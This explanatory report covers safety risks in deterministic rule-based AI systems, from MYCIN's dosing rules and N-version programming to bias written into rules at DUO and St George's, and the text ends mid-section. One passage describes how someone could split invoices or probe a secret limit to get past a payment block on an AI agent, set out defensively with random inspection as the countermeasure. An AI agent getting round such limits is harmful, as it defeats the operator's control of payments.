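# Safety risks that remain in deterministic rule-based AI systems

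## What a deterministic rule-based system is

A rule-based system is a computer program that makes decisions by applying explicit if-then rules. People usually write the rules. For example, officials turn a benefits law into rules about income and residence, and pharmacists turn prescribing guidance into rules about age and weight. The system is deterministic if the same input and stored state always produce the same output. AI researchers have built such programs since about 1970, companies widely adopted them in the 1980s as "expert systems", and they remain in everyday use in 2026. Benefit agencies use them to decide claims, hospitals use them to raise alerts when a prescription conflicts with a patient's record, and software companies use them to restrict agents built on language models, for instance by blocking any payment above a fixed sum. The law does not always count such programs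 as AI, though the research field has long done so.

People who prefer written rules to machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data, often say that an expert can inspect a rule and that the same case always gets the same answer. How much this improves safety depends on how the system gets from the written rules to a decision.

### Facts, rules and the inference engine

In *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, Davis and King divide a rule-based system into three parts: a store of facts, a set of rules, and an interpreter, now usually called an inference engine. A fact records something about the current case, such as a patient's weight. A rule specifies an action to take when a condition is met. The inference engine matches rules to facts and decides which rule to apply next. It contains no knowledge of any particular field, so the same engine can run tax rules or drug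 rules.

The engine works in a cycle. In the match step, it compares the condition of every rule with the facts and collects the rules whose conditions hold. In the select step, it picks one of them. In the act step, it carries out that rule's action, which usually means adding a fact to the store. Programmers call this firing the rule. The cycle repeats with the updated store until no rule matches or the program has its answer.

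In the pure form of the method, rules interact only through the store of facts, never by calling one another. One rule adds a fact to the store, and another rule fires because the fact is there. Davis and King trace both the main convenience and the main difficulty of the method to this arrangement. An author can add a rule without rewriting the others, but any rule can react to any fact, so the author cannot tell from one rule alone when it will fire.

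### Five rules and one patient

Calculating a dose of gentamicin, an antibiotic that the kidneys remove from the blood, illustrates the cycle. The rules below simplify the dosing method of MYCIN, a medical program from Stanford University, as described by Bennett and Scott in *Specialized Explanations for Dosage Selection*. The figures date from the 1970s and are not a guide to current treatment.

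1. Over-two rule: if the patient is over 2 years old, then the standard dose is 1.7 mg per kilogram every 8 hours.
2. Infant rule: if the patient is 2 or younger, then the standard dose is 2.3 mg per kilogram every 8 hours.
3. Kidney rule: if the creatinine clearance is below 80, then the kidneys are impaired.
4. Full-dose rule: if the store holds a standard dose and a weight, then prescribe the standard dose times the weight.
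5. Reduced-dose rule: if the store holds a standard dose and a weight, and the kidneys are impaired, then prescribe the standard dose times the weight times the elimination ratio.

Creatinine clearance measures how fast the kidneys filter the blood, in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size. The elimination ratio is how fast this patient's body eliminates the drug, as a fraction of the normal rate. Bennett and Scott give it as (a + bC) / (a + bN), where C is the patient's clearance, N is the normal clearance for the age group, a is the fraction of the drug that the body loses each hour by routes other than the kidneys, and b is how much the elimination rate rises with each extra unit of clearance. Their patient weighs 70 kg and has a clearance of 42.7 against a normal 100, and his ratio is 0.57.

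Suppose the engine always selects the first matching rule in the list, each rule can fire only once, and the run ends when the store holds a prescription.

| Cycle | Rules that match | Rule that fires | New fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over-two, kidney | Over-two | Standard dose is 1.7 mg per kg |
| 2 | Kidney, full-dose | Kidney | Kidneys are impaired |
| 3 | Full-dose, reduced-dose | Full-dose | Prescribe 119 mg |

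This is the dose for healthy kidneys. The store already held the fact that should have lowered it, and each rule looks sensible by itself. The error occurs in the third cycle, where two rules match and the engine takes the earlier one. Suppose the engine had a policy of choosing the more specific rule when one rule's condition contains everything in another's and something more. The reduced-dose rule would then fire in the third cycle, and the answer would be 119 × 0.57, or about 68 mg. MYCIN rounded to 1.0 mg per kilogram and printed 70 mg.

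Davis and King list five ways for an engine to choose between rules that both apply. It can follow a fixed order of the rules, use a ranking of the facts they match, prefer the most specific rule, consult a network that records which rules take precedence over which, or favour recency by choosing the rule that fired last or the one that mentions the newest fact. Each policy is deterministic as long as ties are broken in a fixed way, but two deterministic policies can give different doses, as the gentamicin case shows. Preferring specific rules is not safe by itself, because if the kidney rule is moved below the full-dose rule in the list, the full-dose rule fires in the second cycle, before the store holds any fact about impairment. A reader needs to know the selection policy as well as the five rules to predict what the system will prescribe.

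The run in the table uses forward chaining, in which the engine starts from the facts and works towards a conclusion. Backward chaining starts from the question. The goal here is a dose, and two rules can supply one. If the engine tries the reduced-dose rule, it needs a standard dose, so it turns to the over-two rule, which requires an age. No rule supplies an age, so the program prints a question for the user. It prints another for the weight. To establish impairment, the engine uses the kidney rule, which leads to a question about creatinine clearance. The user has to answer only questions relevant to the goal. But an engine that tried the full-dose rule first and stopped at the first success would never print the question about the kidneys.

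Missing facts matter as much as order. If the store has no creatinine clearance, the kidney rule cannot match, and the forward run ends at 119 mg without a warning under either policy. In the *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, a user has no kidney measurements for a three-year-old girl, and MYCIN prints an ampicillin dose with a note that it can adjust the dose only if someone supplies them. *A Governance and Evaluation Framework for Deterministic, Rule-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Gárate, Chausa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for antibiotic advice that can output only a class of drug or an abstention, which is a designed refusal to decide that hands the case to a person. A missing mandatory fact can trigger abstention immediately. The paper evaluates the design on invented cases, so it provides no evidence yet about patients.

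### How MYCIN worked

Edward Shortliffe built MYCIN at Stanford in the 1970s with the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan and the physicians Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline. MYCIN advised on infections of the blood, and later on meningitis, often when a doctor had to choose a drug before the laboratory had identified the bacterium. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* explains why the system was needed, citing a study of a 500-bed hospital in which an expert panel judged only 13 per cent of antibiotic treatments rational and 66 per cent clearly irrational.

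The program had 200 rules at first and almost 500 by 1978. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* describes a consultation as simply an attempt to apply one of them, the goal rule. Roughly, the rule was that if some organism requires therapy, and the program has considered organisms that no culture has shown, then it should list the drugs that might work and pick the best. To test whether an organism required therapy, the program turned to a rule about significant disease. That rule led to others about significance, one of which depended on whether the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body. No rule could supply the site, so the program printed a question. In the typescript, the goal rule leads to 43 numbered questions in this way.

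A rule-based system can represent uncertainty and still be fully deterministic. Medical knowledge is rarely certain, so MYCIN's rules and facts carried certainty factors, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* gives a typical rule: if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and able to grow without oxygen, then there is suggestive evidence, at 0.6, that it is bacteroides. The engine multiplied the lowest certainty factor among a rule's conditions by the rule's own, so conditions at 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 in a rule rated 0.8 gave a conclusion at 0.48. This calculation involved no chance, so the same answers from the doctor gave the same result every time.

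MYCIN had less need for the selection policies above because its engine generally tried every rule relevant to a goal and combined the evidence. Doctors could type WHY to see the rule behind the current question, or HOW to see the rules that had established a fact. However, MYCIN calculated doses in specialised routines outside the ordinary rules.

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues tested the rule-based program MYCIN on ten difficult meningitis cases. Seven Stanford physicians and a medical student prescribed for the same cases, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight outside specialists rated all the prescriptions without knowing that a computer had produced some of them. They found 65 per cent of MYCIN's acceptable, against a mean of 55.5 per cent for Stanford's five faculty specialists. Ten cases is a small sample,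 and in three of them MYCIN's prescription did not get majority approval. Still, the result suggests that written rules are not too crude for expert work. MYCIN never entered routine use, in large part because doctors had to type every fact into a terminal.

### Four properties that come apart

Being deterministic, written by people, readable and predictable are four separate properties, though admirers of rule-based systems tend to treat them as one. A rule is written by people if a person chose it, rather than a procedure extracting it from data. It is readable if a person can understand it. A system is predictable, in the sense used here, if a person can work out in advance what it will do.

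A neural network computes its output from millions or billions of numbers that a training procedure has fitted to data. Language models built on such networks usually pick each next word partly at random. An operator can make the network deterministic by switching the randomness off and fixing the order of the arithmetic, so that the same prompt always gets the same reply. But no person wrote the network's numbers, nobody can read a policy from them as they could from a list of rules, and the practical way to find out its reply to a new prompt is to run it.

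A school with too few places might use a program with the rule "if more children apply than there are places, draw names at random". People wrote that rule and any parent can read it, but the system is not deterministic, so a parent can predict only the odds. However, computers often draw lots with a formula that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long, random-looking sequence of digits. If the school keeps the seed as part of the stored state, a second run from that state picks the same children. The lottery is then deterministic, so whether the label applies depends on what counts as part of the system.

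Rule 110 is a deterministic system with eight rules. It acts on a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends on the cell and its two neighbours: 0 if the three read 111, 100 or 000, and 1 in the other five cases. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can. It follows that no general method can tell, for every starting row, whether a given pattern will ever appear. Running the rules for a fixed number of steps shows only whether the pattern appears within those steps.

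| System | Deterministic | Written by people | Readable | Predictable in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five dose rules with a fixed selection policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with pencil and paper |
| Neural network with randomness off | Yes | No | No | No |
| School lottery without a stored seed | No | Yes | Yes | Odds only |
| Rule 110 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Step by step, but not in the long run |

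Working rule sets may never be as hard to predict as Rule 110, but even a small one can be hard to predict from reading its rules. Davis and King discuss a five-rule program by Donald Waterman that adds two single digits by counting upwards. An ordinary five-line program for this is easy to follow. The rules are much harder to follow because their conditions must test again in every cycle which steps have already happened. If the last rule is moved to the front, the program does not add at all. The program also writes new rules as it runs, seven while adding 4 and 2, so its stored state changes and it takes a shorter path the next time.

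An investigator can reproduce a bad decision because the system is deterministic, and a specialist can read the rules and object to a particular one. But neither property is enough to predict what several hundred rules will do together.

### From intention to behaviour

In this report, harm is injury or loss that someone suffers, such as a damaged kidney or a month without benefit payments. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. A fault is a defect in the system's rules, engine or stored data. A failure occurs when the system does something other than what its makers intended.

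In the first gentamicin run, the fault is a selection policy that gives precedence to the full-dose rule. The failure is the output of 119 mg. The hazard is the pending order for that dose at the bedside, and harm occurs only if a nurse gives the drug and it injures the patient. The fault could go unnoticed for years because it doesn't affect patients with healthy kidneys. In a deterministic system, it will produce the same failure whenever the same conditions recur, so the failure is systematic, not random.

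Every decision of a deterministic rule-based system results from a chain of four stages: intention, specification, rules and behaviour. People start with an intention and write it down in a specification, which states what the system is supposed to do. Authors then turn the specification into rules. An engine applies the rules to facts, producing behaviour in the world.

A rule-based system can do exactly what its makers intended and still cause harm if the objective they started with is wrong. Suppose a hospital wants above all to cut its drug bill and orders a program that always prescribes the cheapest antibiotic. Even if the program is written and run without error, it will harm patients who need a more expensive one.

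A specification error occurs when the written specification doesn't match a sound intention. The pharmacists mean to lower the dose for anyone whose kidneys clear the drug slowly, but they write "patients with a diagnosis of kidney disease", which leaves out undiagnosed patients. Rules that match the specification will reproduce the mistake. An authoring error occurs when a rule departs from a correct specification. If the specification sets the threshold at 80 but the programmer types 8, the system treats a patient with a clearance of 42.7 as healthy.

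Correct rules can also produce wrong results. The engine may select the wrong rule, as in the table of cycles, or the facts may be false. MYCIN's question about weight accepted kilograms, or pounds if the user typed the unit. If a nurse enters 154 for a patient who weighs 154 pounds and forgets the unit, MYCIN takes the weight as 154 kilograms, and the standard dose rises from 119 mg to 262 mg.

An unforeseen case is missing from the intention, the specification and the rules alike. For example, dialysis removes gentamicin from the blood between doses. If nobody thought of patients on dialysis, checking the rules against the specification will not reveal the gap, because both omit those patients. The gap comes to light only when such a patient arrives. MYCIN had a similar gap for cholera.

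## Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Safety engineers treat a systematic failure, such as the gentamicin overdose, differently from the failure of a part that wears out. ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018), the international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, covers both. Model Engineering Solutions' *ISO 26262-Compliant Safety Analysis Methods* gives the standard's definitions. A systematic failure has a definite cause, and engineers can eliminate it only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documents. A random hardware failure happens at an unpredictable time in a component's life and follows a probability distribution. For example, a relay's maker may know how many relays in a thousand will stick within ten years, but can't predict when a particular one will.

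The two kinds of failure need different remedies. A spare relay protects well against wear, because two relays rarely wear out in the same hour, but a spare copy of a faulty program doesn't protect against the fault. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* points out that both copies behave in the same faulty way.

Random failures also occur in software that makes random choices, as most language models do when they pick words. Such a failure may not recur when someone reruns the same case. A deterministic program has no such failures unless its hardware breaks.

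### How a program without chance has a failure probability

Engineers nevertheless give deterministic programs a failure probability. On any one case the program is simply right or wrong, and running it again changes nothing. The chance lies in which case arrives next. If F is the set of case types that the program gets wrong, and p(x) is the share of real cases that are of type x, then

probability of failure = the sum of p(x) over every x in F.

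The failure probability is the share of real cases that fall in the set the program gets wrong, so it depends on where people use the program as well as on its rules. With the faulty selection policy, the gentamicin program overdoses every patient with a creatinine clearance below 80. Suppose such patients make up 2 per cent of those at a student clinic and 60 per cent of those on a kidney ward. The failure probability is then 0.02 at the clinic and 0.6 on the ward. A program that has worked well in one place can therefore be far more dangerous at a hospital that copies it unchanged.

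Tests can estimate the failure rate only if they reflect the real mix of cases, which engineers call the operational profile. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) stress that testers must draw cases at random from this profile, and that merely using the system "randomly" doesn't achieve this. A separate difficulty is that the number of tests needed becomes enormous when the failure rate has to be very low.

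### The same 2 per cent in 100,000 cases

Suppose a benefits agency uses a program to approve or deny 100,000 claims, and one of the program's rules is wrong. The rule affects only claims from people with two part-time jobs, which make up 2 per cent of the total, so the program decides 2,000 claims wrongly. If the agency runs every claim again, or takes a majority vote of three runs, it gets the same 2,000 wrong.

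Now suppose the agency uses a model that is wrong 2 per cent of the time, independently on each claim and each run. One run again fails about 2,000 people. A second run also fails about 2,000, but only about 40 of them are the same people. In a majority vote of three, a claimant gets the wrong answer if at least two runs are wrong, which has the probability

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.001184.

That is about 118 people. A vote of five runs would reduce the number to about 8. The agency could also accept only unanimous answers and pass the rest to caseworkers. They would get about 5,900 claims, and the agency would accept fewer than one wrong answer on average.

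The difference also matters without any voting. If the agency decides all the claims afresh each year for five years, both systems make about 10,000 wrong decisions. The rule gets the same 2,000 people wrong every year, while the model's errors fall on about 9,600 people, nearly all of them only once. Most households can survive one bad year more easily than five, so two systems with the same error rate can do very different amounts of harm. The rule's errors are easier to trace, though, because the people affected have something in common. A caseworker who works out why the rule failed one claimant with two jobs can find the other 1,999, but the model's independent errors have no shared pattern to search for.

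### Language models repeat errors too

The reduction from 2,000 to 118 depends entirely on the assumption that the model's errors are independent, and there is good reason to doubt it. A language model may find some cases easy and misread others every time. If it is wrong on a given case with probability q, then a majority of three is wrong with probability 3q² − 2q³. This is lower than q when q is below one half, and higher when q is above it. Voting therefore makes matters worse on exactly the cases that a model usually gets wrong. An average error rate of 2 per cent says nothing about how the errors fall:

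| How the errors fall | Wrong after one run | Wrong after a vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong by chance on any case, 2% of the time | 2,000 | 118 |
| Always wrong on 1% of cases, wrong by chance about 1% of the time on the rest | 2,000 | 1,030 |
| Always wrong on 2% of cases | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, compared eight language models from Anthropic and OpenAI with a constraint solver, a deterministic program that works out whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all be true at once. Their 225 test cases covered two requirements of British citizenship law, an invented law on spacecraft crews and an invented insurance policy. In each comparison, the language models got the text of the rules and the facts of the case, and had to say whether the applicant qualified. The solver got the same facts and a formal version of the rules.

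The spacecraft law requires a pilot to have 500 flight hours and a licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt unless the mission is orbital, and anyone with at least 1,000 hours is exempt in all circumstances. A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence therefore meets the requirement, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got this case wrong in all three runs. In March 2026, Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 spacecraft cases right and GPT-5.4 got all 68. All the leading models got every case right on the citizenship rules, which have simpler exceptions.

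Simpson and colleagues then ran Opus 4.6 ten times on each of the seven cases it had failed, with some randomness in its choice of words. It gave no right answers in 70 runs. If the chance of a right answer was the same on all seven cases, it was below about 4.2 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. A majority vote would still have been wrong on all seven cases. The smaller GPT-5-mini was less consistent and gave one right answer in three runs on several of the hard cases. If that is its true rate of right answers, a majority vote of three runs would have raised its chance of error on such a case from 67 to 74 per cent.

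The solver got all 225 cases right, but the researchers marked every answer against the formal rules they had given the solver, so it could hardly fail. All three researchers also have an interest in the result, because they work for Aethis, which develops the solver and is trialling it in British immigration work. The lead author, who is not a lawyer, wrote the insurance cases and their expected answers, and no specialist in construction insurance has checked them. In their favour, the researchers published the cases and the code, and withdrew an earlier finding when they could not reproduce it. The evidence of repeated errors doesn't depend on the solver's score, because a reader can check the case of the 59-year-old pilot by hand.

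The product had a smaller advantage in an outside test. A language model extracted the facts and the solver applied the rules, and together they got 94.8 per cent right on 949 questions from LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks. On the six tasks the researchers picked at random, the combination's lead over Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 was too small to rule out chance. Its large lead over GPT-5.4 came mostly from a prompt format that didn't suit that model.

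The repeated errors did not last, either. When Simpson and colleagues ran the spacecraft cases again in April 2026, with the same prompt and under the same model name, Opus 4.6 got 67 of 68 right. Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60, which may be chance. On the insurance cases, GPT-5.4 rose from 56 of 58 to all 58. Neither company had announced a new version. Most of these changes were improvements, but an agency that had tested its model in March would have been running something different in April without knowing it.

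The objection is right that language models make systematic errors as well as random ones, and an accuracy score doesn't show the proportion of each. An agency can find out by running the same cases several times and comparing the answers with known correct ones. Agreement between runs isn't enough, because a model can give the same wrong answer 70 times in a row.

### Separately written programs with shared faults

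Engineers have long hoped to deal with systematic failure through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately. The system runs all the versions on each input and takes the majority answer. Each version will contain faults, but if the teams make different mistakes, the versions that are right on a given input will outvote the one that is wrong.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave students at two American universities the same specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked separately and produced 27 versions. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every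 version. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program. Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 per cent of inputs.

If the versions failed independently, the probability of two or more failing on the same input would be 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is the probability that none fails and P₁ the probability that exactly one does, both calculated from the versions' individual failure rates. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) gives an expected 127 joint failures per million inputs, but Knight and Leveson observed 1,255. Eight versions failed together on two of the inputs.

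Some of the shared faults were mistakes in geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. This made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that different people go wrong in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier project had already debugged.

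Suppose two teams each write a benefits program that is wrong on 2 per cent of claims. If the errors are independent, both programs will be wrong on the same claim in 0.04 per cent of cases, or 40 in 100,000. If instead all the errors fall among the hardest 4 per cent of claims, and each program independently has an even chance of getting a hard claim wrong, each is still wrong on 2 per cent overall. But both are now wrong on a quarter of the hard claims, or 1,000 in every 100,000 claims.

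The experiment used students, one problem and programs of at most about a thousand lines. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked it, and Knight and Leveson accused them, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, of making inaccurate statements about it. In a recent replication, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million inputs, two or more of these versions failed together 429 times, against about 115 expected by chance. Many contained the same mistake. Instead of finding the smallest circle that contains three points, they computed the circle that passes through all three, which is much larger for a long, flat triangle.

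Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every group of three versions and found that the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a majority vote of three. They call this strong evidence for the method. However, one very poor version accounted for more than half of all the individual failures. Without it, the single-version average would have been about 173, so much of the gain came from outvoting one bad program. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three versions share.

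A second program may be worth having as a backup, but multiplying the two failure rates is not a reliable way to estimate how often both will fail. If each fails once in 10,000 cases, the pair may fail together more often than once in 100 million. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot establish that failures are independent at such extreme levels of reliability. Bloomfield and Rushby agree and recommend using a diverse backup for a more modest purpose. In a nuclear power station, for example, a limitation system steps in when the ordinary control system lets the plant drift out of its safe range. It probably reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, but the safety case rests on the shutdown system, which engineers have built and checked to a much higher standard.

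A system can also stop when two versions disagree, instead of having versions vote. Knight and Leveson describe railway software around Gothenburg that turned the signals red if its two programs disagreed. This catches a fault in one program but not a fault that both share. It also requires a safe state to fall back on, which trains have and a patient with a serious infection may not.

A backup is more useful if it relies on different information. A simple limit on the size of a gentamicin dose would not catch the overdose of 119 mg, since that is the correct dose for someone of the same weight with healthy kidneys. A check on the drug level in the patient's blood might catch it, whatever mistake in the rules had caused it.

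### What repeatability is worth

Because a deterministic program repeats its errors, people can investigate them. A claimant's lawyer can rerun a disputed claim and get the same decision. An auditor can change one fact at a time, such as the number of jobs, and see which change turns an approval into a denial. If the program's output varied between runs, the auditor would need many runs to tell the effect of the changed fact from chance.

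Repairs also last. Once someone corrects the rule about two jobs, that mistake will not return until someone changes the rules again, and the agency can rerun old claims to see which decisions have changed. Commercial aviation relies on lasting repairs. Airlines report incidents, investigators look for the cause, and the American regulator orders every operator of the aircraft type to correct the fault. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which such repairs greatly improve long-run safety, even if the fleet keeps flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect.

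Language models are harder to correct through instructions. Simpson and colleagues told Opus 4.6 to consider each exemption separately, which was sound advice. The model then turned away four qualified applicants instead of seven, but it began accepting unqualified ones, 20 in all, and its overall score fell from 61 to 44 out of 68. The researchers tried only one such prompt on this model, so a better one may exist.

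When a system applies its rules identically every time, one fault affects every matching case. If a hundred caseworkers misunderstand the law in different ways, each will get some claims wrong, but a claimant who reapplies may meet someone who gets it right. A program with a wrong rule will make the same mistake each time that claimant reapplies, and it can repeat the error thousands of times before the first complaint arrives. The rule is easy to fix only after someone notices the error, and people may mistake consistent answers for correct ones.

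Repetition also helps anyone who wants to get around a rule. Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay invoices but blocks any payment above £1,000. A fraudster who wants £5,000 can send five invoices for £1,000 each, and if this works once, it will work every week. Keeping the limit secret is only a partial defence. If the limit is between £1 and £10,000, a fraudster who halves the range with each attempt can find it to the pound in at most 14 attempts, because the same amount always gets the same result.

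The company could limit the total paid to each supplier, which would close this gap but create another threshold that someone could find and stay under. It could also reintroduce some randomness. If the program gives each permitted payment a one-in-twenty chance of being sent to a person for inspection, five payments have a 77 per cent chance of all escaping inspection, and twenty have a 36 per cent chance. The company can still audit how payments were selected if it stores the random seed, as in the school lottery, and keeps it secret from the people who send invoices.

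Learned systems can also suffer from repeatable attacks. Bloomfield and Rushby describe patterns that make an image classifier misread any picture an attacker adds them to. Finding such a pattern takes some skill, but anyone who reads the payment rule can see how to split an invoice.

### Where variation comes back

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes conventional software as "(essentially) deterministic". The qualification matters in practice because users rarely see all of a program's input and stored state, so a deterministic system can look erratic to them.

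Timing is one source of variation. Suppose a laboratory enters a patient's creatinine clearance at 10:05. With correct rules, the same order for gentamicin produces a dose of 119 mg at 10:04 and 68 mg at 10:06. Timing can even make two correct programs disagree. Knight and Leveson describe how two processors on the Airbus A310 ran separate programs for the wing flaps without being synchronized. The system disconnected only if the outputs differed by more than a set amount, and then only after a delay.

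Stored data can have a similar effect. In one of the 27 versions of the missile program, the programmer forgot to set a result on one path through the code. The program then returned whatever was already in that part of memory, which was acceptable on some calls and wrong on others. This version failed 607 times in a million. The fault was systematic because it was always present in the program, but someone who repeated a failed case could easily have got the right answer and concluded that nothing was wrong.

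Inputs can change too, especially when something other than a person supplies them. In the LegalBench test, Simpson and colleagues used language models to turn written descriptions into facts for the solver. With the same solver and rules, the system got 90.4 per cent of 94 questions about hearsay evidence right when Sonnet 4.6 extracted the facts, and 86.2 per cent when Opus 4.7 did. If the extracting model's output varies from run to run, or its maker updates the model, the decisions can vary too, even though every later step is deterministic.

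An investigator who wants to reproduce a decision needs a record of the exact inputs, the stored data and the version of the rules at the time. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that such logging may need the same care as the safety functions. Their example is the British Post Office's Horizon computer system, which was at the centre of a series of miscarriages of justice and whose failures were difficult to prove.

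## Learned bias and bias written into rules

Hand-written rules remove the risk of learned bias as well as chance variation. Learned bias is an unfair or misleading pattern that a model picks up from its training data. A program that isn't trained can't learn accidental correlations or learn to repeat past decisions, and it has no training data for anyone to corrupt.

An accidental correlation is a match between a fact and an outcome that exists only by coincidence. Suppose an agency has records of ten past claims, some fraudulent, with 1,000 yes-or-no facts about each, such as whether the house number is even. If none of these facts has anything to do with fraud, and each is as likely to be yes as no, a given fact has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten outcomes. The chance that at least one of the thousand matches is 1 − (1023/1024)^1000, or about 62 per cent. A procedure that searches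 for the best predictor of fraud may well find such a fact and use it. More records make these coincidences rarer. A person writing rules by hand would probably not think of using house numbers.

A model that imitates past decisions can copy their bias even when data are plentiful. If caseworkers have long refused too many claims from one district, a model trained on their decisions will tend to do the same. Errors in the records can do similar damage, whether they are careless or introduced by an attacker. An attacker who wants to corrupt a hand-written system has to change its rules or the facts of a case.

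But people who write rules also draw on experience, and they can write down a prejudice as easily as a sound judgement. A rule that gives women fewer points, for example, is written bias.

### Neutral rules with unequal effects

A rule can also affect groups unequally without mentioning them, if the groups differ in something the rule mentions. Suppose an agency pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents, and inspects every student whose address is within 5 km of their parents' home. In both groups below, 4 per cent of students are not entitled to the grant, wherever they live.

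| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students with the grant | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Inspected because they live near their parents | 1,800 (20%) | 500 (50%) |
| Not entitled to the grant | 360 | 40 |
| Not entitled, and caught | 72 | 20 |
| Honest students inspected | 1,728 | 480 |

An honest student in group B is two and a half times as likely to get a visit as one in group A. The agency's 2,300 inspections find 92 students who are not entitled, the same number it could expect from choosing 2,300 students at random. Group B makes up 10 per cent of the students who are not entitled but 22 per cent of those caught, so the agency's records make the group look more dishonest than it is. If the agency later trained a model on these records, the model would learn the bias that the written rule produced.

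Unequal effects are not always unfair. If false claims were much more common near the parental home, the agency would have a reason for its rule, and someone would have to weigh that reason against the burden on group B. European law similarly treats a neutral practice that puts one group at a particular disadvantage as indirect discrimination, unless the practice serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

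The example simplifies a real case. From 2012 to 2023 the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a rule-based program to score more than 350,000 students and help decide which ones to check. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, by Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, describes how it gave each student a risk score between 0 and 180. Younger students, those in vocational education and those living near their parents got higher scores. Students with a migration background usually live closer to their parents, according to NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background* (2024). In 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation.

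The Dutch data protection authority found that the criteria rested on "experience and common sense" and had no objective justification, DataGuidance reports. PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024) reports that DUO never evaluated how the program worked. DUO therefore had no good evidence that the burden on these students served any purpose.

The rules were probably not the only cause. Even among students with low risk scores, inspectors visited those of non-European descent more often than others, according to national statistics office figures reported in Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). DUO's staff made the final selection, and their choices may have widened the gap.

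### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a program with hand-written rules that marked down women and applicants with non-European names. Lowry and Macpherson's *A Blot on the Profession* (1988) explains that about 2,000 people applied each year and the school interviewed roughly a quarter of them. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, developed the program to reduce the work of choosing whom to interview, and the school hoped it would also make the choices more consistent.

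Franglen analysed how the human selectors made decisions, wrote a program to do the same, and modified it until it matched them closely. By 1979 its scores had a correlation of 90–95 per cent with the selectors' gradings, which means that the two sets of scores rose and fell together closely, not that program and selectors agreed on 90–95 per cent of applicants. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection. The application form did not record race, so the school deduced it from surname and place of birth. Women and members of ethnic minorities were less likely to get an interview, whatever their academic record. Lowry and Macpherson report that as many as 60 applicants a year may have missed out on an interview solely because of their sex or racial origin.

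*A racist episode a necessary reminder* (Collier, 2020) describes how the bias came to light. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, had written the dean four letters about how it selected students and received one reply, which did not address his concerns. In November 1986 he happened to pass an office where an administrator, William Evans, was entering applications, and saw questions about sex and ethnicity on the screen. He asked Evans to enter the current applicant as a white man, and the score was 19. When Evans changed the entry to a non-white woman, the score became 37. Lower scores were better, so the school would have interviewed an applicant who scored 19 and rejected one who scored 37.

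Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced race discrimination law. The commission found the school guilty, and the school accepted the findings and revised its admissions procedures, as a minister told Parliament (Hansard, *St. George's Medical School*, 1988). By the time Lowry and Macpherson wrote, the school had offered places to three applicants it had earlier rejected.

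Franglen wrote this program's bias into its rules by hand. He adjusted the program until its output matched past decisions, much as a training procedure would. People who write rules by hand can therefore still imitate other people's decisions, including any bias in them.

Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program reflected existing bias and introduced no new bias. They add that 12 per cent of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5 per cent at Westminster Medical School, so the program's use doesn't show that St George's was worse than other medical schools.

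### The race coefficient in kidney formulas

Some rules contain numbers that come from data. Doctors routinely estimate how well the kidneys filter the blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product, because measuring the filtration rate directly is laborious. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, a formula published in 2009 gives

estimated rate = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.159 if he is Black.

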